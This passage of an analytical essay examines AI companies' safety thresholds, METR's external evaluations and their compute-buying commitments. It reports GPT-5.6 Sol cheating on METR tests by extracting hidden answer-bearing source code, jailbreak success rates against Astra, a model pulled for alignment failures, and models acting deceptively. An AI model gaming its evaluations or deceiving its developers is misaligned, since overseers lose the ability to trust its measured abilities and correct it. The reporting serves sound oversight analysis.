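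The effectiveness of the safeguards is harder to judge. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting round a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, someone who made eight attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Other layers, such as separate classifiers and checks on risky accounts, should stop many of those attempts. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided when the protections were good enough.

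The consequences of reaching Critical may also have changed. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment paper described that level as triggering a pause in further development. The rule then applied to the risk left after safeguards, so development of a Critical model with strong protections might have been allowed to continue. Even so, a reader of that description would probably have expected a longer pause than the one that followed.

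According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #188*, OpenAI later pulled a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of alignment failures. A model is aligned if it does what its developers intend, and it can fail at that without becoming more capable. A plan triggered only by capability levels could miss such failures.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A two-week pause sets a company back only a little. If rivals double their time horizon every four months, a company that stops completely falls behind by about 8% in two weeks and by a factor of two in four months. OpenAI's pause is therefore weak evidence about whether any company would wait for a safeguard that was months late.

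According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause both deployment and development as needed until the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic weakened that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

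A serious argument for the change is that if only the careful companies stop, the most capable models will come from the others. Karnofsky had suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause for cases where a developer that ignores such commitments is close to building a more capable model. As Semafor describes it, Anthropic's condition seems broader, because an equally careful competitor could also release Anthropic from its pledge.

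This rule requires a pause only when one company has a significant lead, and the leading developers are often close together. If two companies adopted the rule and were a month apart, neither would have to pause, even if both agreed that their models had crossed a dangerous threshold. In the earlier example, the model would then be unprotected for the four months that the safeguard was late.

Companies could avoid this by agreeing to pause together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. A joint pause would protect each company from falling behind the others that joined, but each would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

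### When people dispute whether the line has been crossed

Another threshold in Anthropic's current policy is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) In an August 2026 risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this point, and it invited METR to check.

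METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. In November it estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, it thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI but called that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

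The estimate is very close to the threshold of 2. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 shortly before, and METR's was higher because it included new unreleased models. METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger. It also warned that its index covers only tasks that are easy to check. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report and the policy that the threshold "has already been crossed", as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

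More data might narrow the range, but the decision depends mainly on the burden of proof. If Anthropic must act unless it can rule out a doubling, it has to act, because the interval extends well above 2. It can wait if the rule requires action only once a doubling is nearly certain. A commitment that gives a number without saying which rule applies lets the company choose the rule after seeing the result.

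This threshold also matters for all the others. If progress is twice as fast, a warning that would have given eight months' notice at the old pace gives about four. Anyone who calculated a margin from the older trend would have to recalculate it.

*Retroactive if-then commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues that someone writing thresholds in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, yet development has continued. The post proposes that companies carry out the commitments they would have made then.

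People may change a threshold as they get close to it. But some old thresholds deserved to be replaced, because people in 2020 knew little about which behaviour would prove dangerous. Karnofsky also warned in 2024 that many of the first tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two. A company could guard against convenient revisions by publishing the reason for each change and applying it only to later models.

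### When one test gives three answers

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got three results, depending on how it scored the cheating. The last column of the table compares them with the invented 40-hour danger level.

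| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Compared with 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1.8 doublings below |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 0.8 doublings above |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | At least 2.8 doublings above |

The highest result is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR considered none of the three results a robust measurement. Without one, it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model's abilities weren't far beyond those of its rivals, which is close to making a forecast.

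All three estimates are above the early warning level of 10 hours, so a developer using the two-doubling margin would start building its safeguard whichever estimate it believed, though the lowest interval extends down to 5 hours. The early warning level is also easier to test than a trigger at 40 hours, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the set of tasks it was using.

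It would also help to decide in advance how to score cheating. METR usually counts it as a failure, which makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do. But a model that breaks into a test's hidden files has shown some of the ability that a cyberattack trigger is meant to detect, so counting that attempt as a failure could be a mistake.

Capability tests also become less informative as models improve. The longest task in AISI's main cyber set takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. AISI can still calculate time horizons only because it limits how much text a model may process per task, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. That error could delay safeguards just as models approach the threshold for them. AISI's set also has few long tasks, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest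 tasks.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. Models could therefore appear close to a threshold for automated AI research on coding tests but far from it on tests of judgement.

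Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests like METR's greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of task AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If he is right, a trigger based on these tests will usually go off too early. That is safer than going off too late, but a company that keeps responding to false alarms may start to ignore them.

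### Outside checks and legal duties

Mengesha and colleagues object that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Outside audits are the obvious remedy, and the two METR studies show how far such audits have progressed.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of OpenAI's review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

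The terms at Anthropic were better. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Readers can see that METR thinks progress has roughly doubled in speed, but they can't check most of the reasons. If an auditor shared the full evidence with a government regulator, the regulator could challenge the auditor's conclusions without competitors seeing the evidence.

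Both kinds of access depend on the company's consent. In the autumn of 2026 the leading US developers signed what thezvi calls a "morally binding" White House accord, which called for evaluators to work inside the companies. The accord carries no penalty, so a company that shut its evaluators out would face only embarrassment.

Karnofsky never expected voluntary commitments to be enough. In 2024 he proposed that companies and governments first experiment with them, then turn what worked into industry standards with outside audits. Regulations would follow once the methods were mature, perhaps in as little as two years. Some governments already require developers to have safety frameworks. A law that applied to every developer would also ease companies' worry that pausing would put them behind competitors, at least domestic ones, because those competitors would have to follow the same rule.

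A statute that ties safeguards to a particular test could be out of date before it took effect, so legislators would do better to name the dangerous capability and let a regulator choose and replace the tests. The regulator would also need enough expertise to challenge a company's results and the authority to order a pause. Without that authority, it could find that a safeguard that takes 12 months to build would be four months late, and be unable to stop the model from being used in the meantime.

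## Buying computing capacity for uncertain AI growth

AI companies face a similar planning problem when they buy *compute*, the chips and data centres that train and run their models. They must order it long before they know how much customers will use, and demand could jump if the models become much more capable. Anthropic has bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The article is an analysis of the S-1, the document Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

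### How long capacity takes to arrive

A data centre can't open until its chips, building and power supply are all ready. In November 2026 OpenAI signed a six-year deal with the cloud company TensorWave for 457 megawatts of capacity (data centres are measured by the power they draw). OpenAI should get the first capacity in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists a 20-year Anthropic lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, from a July 2026 filing, with delivery spread over 2027 and 2028. Anthropic also has deals for Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, which will arrive between 2028 and 2031.

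The grid connection can be the slowest part of building a data centre. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies northern Virginia's data centres, said the largest new ones might wait up to seven years to be connected. Some buyers therefore pay for power before they commit to anything else. An unnamed cloud company agreed to pay the developer Fermi $200 million in advance, partly for the power supply to a Texas campus, before signing a lease. Such a payment works much like an option, because the buyer can start the slowest part early and leave the largest commitment for later.

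A company can also supply its own power. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had committed $3.4 billion for gas-fired generators, though Reuters couldn't verify this.

Neighbours and regulators can delay a project too. Local opposition disrupted at least 45 data-centre projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to a research group quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres*. In June the US energy regulator told six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports. A company ordering capacity now can't be sure which rules will apply when it wants to connect.

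### Why Amodei doesn't buy as if he were certain

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast the company's purchases of computing capacity. He had a hunch that very powerful AI, which he called a "country of geniuses in a data center", would arrive in 2026 or 2027, though he wouldn't be surprised to be wrong by a year or two. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold each year and was running at about $10 billion a year. Two more years at that rate would take it to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and the company would need to order the computing capacity well before then.

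Suppose it ordered $1,000 billion a year of compute, starting at the end of 2027.

| Growth after the order | Revenue at the end of 2027 (billion dollars a year) | Gap between revenue and the compute bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 1,000 | 0 |
| Slightly slower than tenfold | 800 | 200 |
| Fivefold a year | 250 | 750 |
| Tenfold a year, starting a year late | 100 | 900 |

Amodei said that even with revenue of $800 billion "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". In the last row, the company is right about everything except the year. Its revenue would cover the bill by the end of 2028, but it would first have to borrow most of a trillion dollars.

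He concluded that Anthropic should buy hundreds of billions of dollars of compute instead of trillions. It could then serve customers if growth was strong, though not if revenue kept growing tenfold. Things "would have to go pretty badly" before it was in financial trouble. He also pointed out that nobody could produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027.

The critical fraction shows how much of this caution comes from the fear of bankruptcy. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. If extra compute earned the same, Anthropic would lose $1.08 in profit for each dollar of compute it was short and waste $1 for each dollar of compute it didn't use. The critical fraction would be 1.08/2.08, or 52%, so Anthropic should order roughly enough for its median forecast of demand. According to a brokerage cited in Business Today's *Anthropic's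 $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026), revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, which lowers the critical fraction to 42%.

Those ratios include the compute Anthropic uses for research. Serving customers cost only $2.38 billion in the first half of the year and brought in $16.29 billion. These figures imply a critical fraction of about 85% before marketing costs and fees to sales partners, which would justify ordering far more than the median. But the rule weights every wasted dollar equally, and a company that can absorb $10 billion of excess capacity may not survive $200 billion of it.

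A company that buys more compute than its customers use can train better models with the surplus. Amodei said that a company with too few customers would have plenty of compute for research and no profit. The surplus helps only if the company can pay its suppliers until the better models earn money.

### Planning for tenfold growth and getting eightyfold

Within three months Anthropic had made the opposite error, planning for too little growth. In May, Amodei said that the company had planned to grow tenfold a year, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of eightyfold in the first quarter, which he called "too hard to handle" (VentureBeat). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) had already reported in April that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages.

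The two growth rates make the error look larger than it was. If demand grows eightyfold in a year, it triples every quarter, and if it grows tenfold, it multiplies by about 1.8 every quarter. After one quarter, demand was therefore about 70% above plan, which is still a serious shortage because new capacity normally takes more than a year to arrive.

Anthropic filled part of the gap by renting data-centre capacity from a rival, Elon Musk's SpaceX (Fortune, 2026). The price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's share filing, quoted in Willison (2026). Capacity began arriving in the month the companies signed, because the data centres already existed. By October the companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered.

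Anthropic had bought too little capacity and was lucky that a rival had some to spare and was willing to rent it out. If powerful AI raised demand for every company at once, rivals might have none to spare. Even in 2026, Anthropic probably paid more because it bought late, since it says that short-term compute usually costs more per unit.

The first quarter was also a poor guide to the rest of the year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, or a little over fourfold annualised. If revenue had kept tripling every quarter, the third-quarter figure would have been more than $40 billion. At the tenfold growth a year that Anthropic had planned for, it would have been about $15 billion, much closer to the actual figure.

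That doesn't fully vindicate the plan, because a company can't earn revenue from customers it has no capacity to serve. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its supply of compute, so its sales understate what customers wanted. But thezvi attributes the slower third quarter partly to competitors having better models for a time. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed, and a planner using 2026 sales to forecast 2028 demand would have the same difficulty.

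### OpenAI's plan through 2030

OpenAI's reported plans grew during 2026. The table uses figures from Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

| Plan | Amount (billion dollars) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute by 2030, February | About 600 | Target OpenAI gave investors publicly |
| Compute and infrastructure 2026–30, July | About 856 | Private presentation seen by the Financial Times |
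| Cash shortfall 2026–30, May | About 305 | Earlier company projection, reported by the press |
| Cash shortfall 2026–30, July | 278 | The July presentation |
| Revenue in 2030, July | 350 | The July presentation |

Only the February figure was public. The July figures come from the Financial Times's account of a company presentation it had seen, and Reuters couldn't reach OpenAI for comment (CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026)). The 43% increase may also be smaller than it looks because, as Stan notes, the February target covered only compute, while the July figure included infrastructure.

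In the July plan, OpenAI's revenue rises from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year. That is far below the growth rates in Amodei's example, but a delay would still be expensive. Suppose revenue stayed at $36 billion in 2027 and then followed the planned path a year late. The period through 2030 would include a second $36 billion year instead of the $350 billion year, so total revenue would fall by $314 billion. If OpenAI didn't cut spending, its cash shortfall would grow from $278 billion to $592 billion.

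OpenAI would probably cut some spending, but the amount depends on its contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally by a small financial site, counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts, most of which have no published cancellation terms.

### Who pays if growth is late

Anthropic's contract terms are public because of its share sale. On 10 November it disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with some payments running to 2045. The contracts below are among the largest. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* gives the updated amounts for Google and Microsoft, and the rest come from Tom's Hardware.

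| Supplier | Amount (billion dollars) | If Anthropic needs less |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About 161.2 | It keeps paying rent on five-year leases |
| Google | At least 121.3 | It pays the minimum anyway |
| SpaceXAI | Up to 120.5 | It can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least 110 | It pays the minimum anyway |
| Microsoft | At least 47.2 | It pays the minimum, except for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
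| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | It pays for capacity that Nscale delivers on time |
| Lambda | About 41.3 | It can currently cancel 34.9 |

Under a *minimum payment*, the customer pays for a set amount even if it uses less. If Anthropic bought only $80 billion of services from Amazon by 2036, it would still owe the other $30 billion, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. The supplier can build without worrying about demand, and the AI company bears the risk that growth comes later than expected.

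The SpaceXAI contract puts more of that risk on the supplier. But it is an imperfect option because SpaceXAI, a competitor, can also leave on 90 days' notice. If demand surged, SpaceXAI might want the capacity back just when Anthropic needed it most. Anthropic can cancel most of the Lambda contract only because Lambda didn't secure a site in time, and Anthropic says it doesn't currently intend to cancel.

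These two exits cover about a quarter of the amounts in the table. The share was similar across all of Anthropic's commitments at the start of November, when $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total was subject to conditions or termination rights (Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026)).

Suppliers and lenders limit their risk by building and paying in stages. Investors led by Apollo, an asset manager, committed $34.5 billion to buy TPUs that Anthropic will lease. Epoch AI expects them to release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would have to cover up to about $29 billion of the debt, and the lenders could take the chips. But Anthropic would be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak, which is also when used chips would be worth least.

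Reselling spare capacity has the same weakness. SpaceX found a tenant quickly because Anthropic urgently needed compute. In a general slump, every AI company would have capacity to rent out and few would want it.

Anthropic can pass little of the risk to its customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of them can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. The company has been offering discounts to customers who accept fixed minimums.

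Anthropic's near-term bills look manageable. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, about the same as its annualized third-quarter revenue, and it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. The greater danger is the later bills, which average $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030 and bring the total to about $452 billion. Revenue would have to grow by about 70% just to cover those bills, leaving nothing for staff or other expenses.

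### How electricity planners discount requests

A utility that receives a request to power a large data centre has to judge whether the centre will be built. In August 2026 TensorWave agreed to lease up to 650 megawatts at Fermi's Texas campus. The deal lapsed when the companies missed a deadline, and Fermi announced an agreement with another customer for 600 megawatts. A planner who had counted both agreements would have expected up to 1,250 megawatts of demand, about twice what the remaining agreement covered.

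In its 2025 long-term forecast, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, counted only about half the power that new data centres had requested, because it had found that existing ones drew only about half of what they had asked for. It also assumed that new data centres would start six months late. A request for 1,000 megawatts from January 2028 would therefore enter the forecast as about 500 megawatts from July 2028.

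The method uses evidence that the utility has but that isn't in the AI companies' promises. Its weakness is that past data centres may be a bad reference class for a jump in AI demand, which could make many companies use their full capacity at once. But discounting too little may leave other customers paying for power lines that nobody needs. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres require, though it is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres.

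### What the orders reveal about timelines

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, told Amodei that Anthropic's compute purchases didn't match Amodei's forecasts. Patel argued that someone who expected a country of geniuses within one to three years should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. He said Anthropic's spending looked more like that of a company ten years away from trillions of dollars in value.

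Amodei answered that the industry was buying on roughly that scale. He estimated that it would build 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029, at a yearly cost of $10–15 billion per gigawatt. That comes to $1–1.5 trillion a year for the 2028 capacity and $3–4.5 trillion a year for the 2029 capacity. This projection of the industry's growth doesn't explain Anthropic's own orders.

His better answer was that revenue may lag behind the technology. In the slowest case he found plausible, the country of geniuses arrives in 2028 and takes another two years to bring in trillions of dollars. A company has to pay for compute out of revenue, so it can expect powerful AI very soon and still order computing capacity as if it would arrive later.

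The risk of bankruptcy makes it even harder to infer what a company expects from its orders. Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance that tenfold growth will continue on time and a 40% chance that it will be a year late. If it orders enough capacity for on-time growth, it has a 40% chance of bankruptcy, so it will probably order much less. A company that expects only steady growth in ordinary software sales might place the same order.

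Anthropic's commitments after September 2027 are slightly above the $100 billion of revenue in Amodei's late case and less than half of the $250 billion in his fivefold case. The company is clearly counting on substantial growth, but its survival does not depend on tenfold growth continuing. The commitments are weak evidence of whether it expects transformative AI in 2028 or 2038, and Anthropic may add to them.

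OpenAI's plan is no easier to interpret. Its forecast of $350 billion in revenue for 2030 seems low for a company that expects AI to transform the economy by then. But OpenAI prepared the presentation for a computing deal, and a company seeking a supplier's confidence may prefer a forecast that sounds achievable. The amount it can buy also depends on what lenders and partners will finance. A company may also order more because it fears losing customers to a rival with more compute.

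Large fixed bills can also make it harder for a company to act on its beliefs about danger. In September, Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities. The next month, Anthropic said in its S-1 that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It might still be able to meet them if it paused training, because at least 66% of its compute goes to research and development, and during a shortage it could use some of that to serve customers. But if rivals kept releasing better models, many of those customers could leave within weeks, while the minimum payments to Google and Amazon would run into the 2030s.
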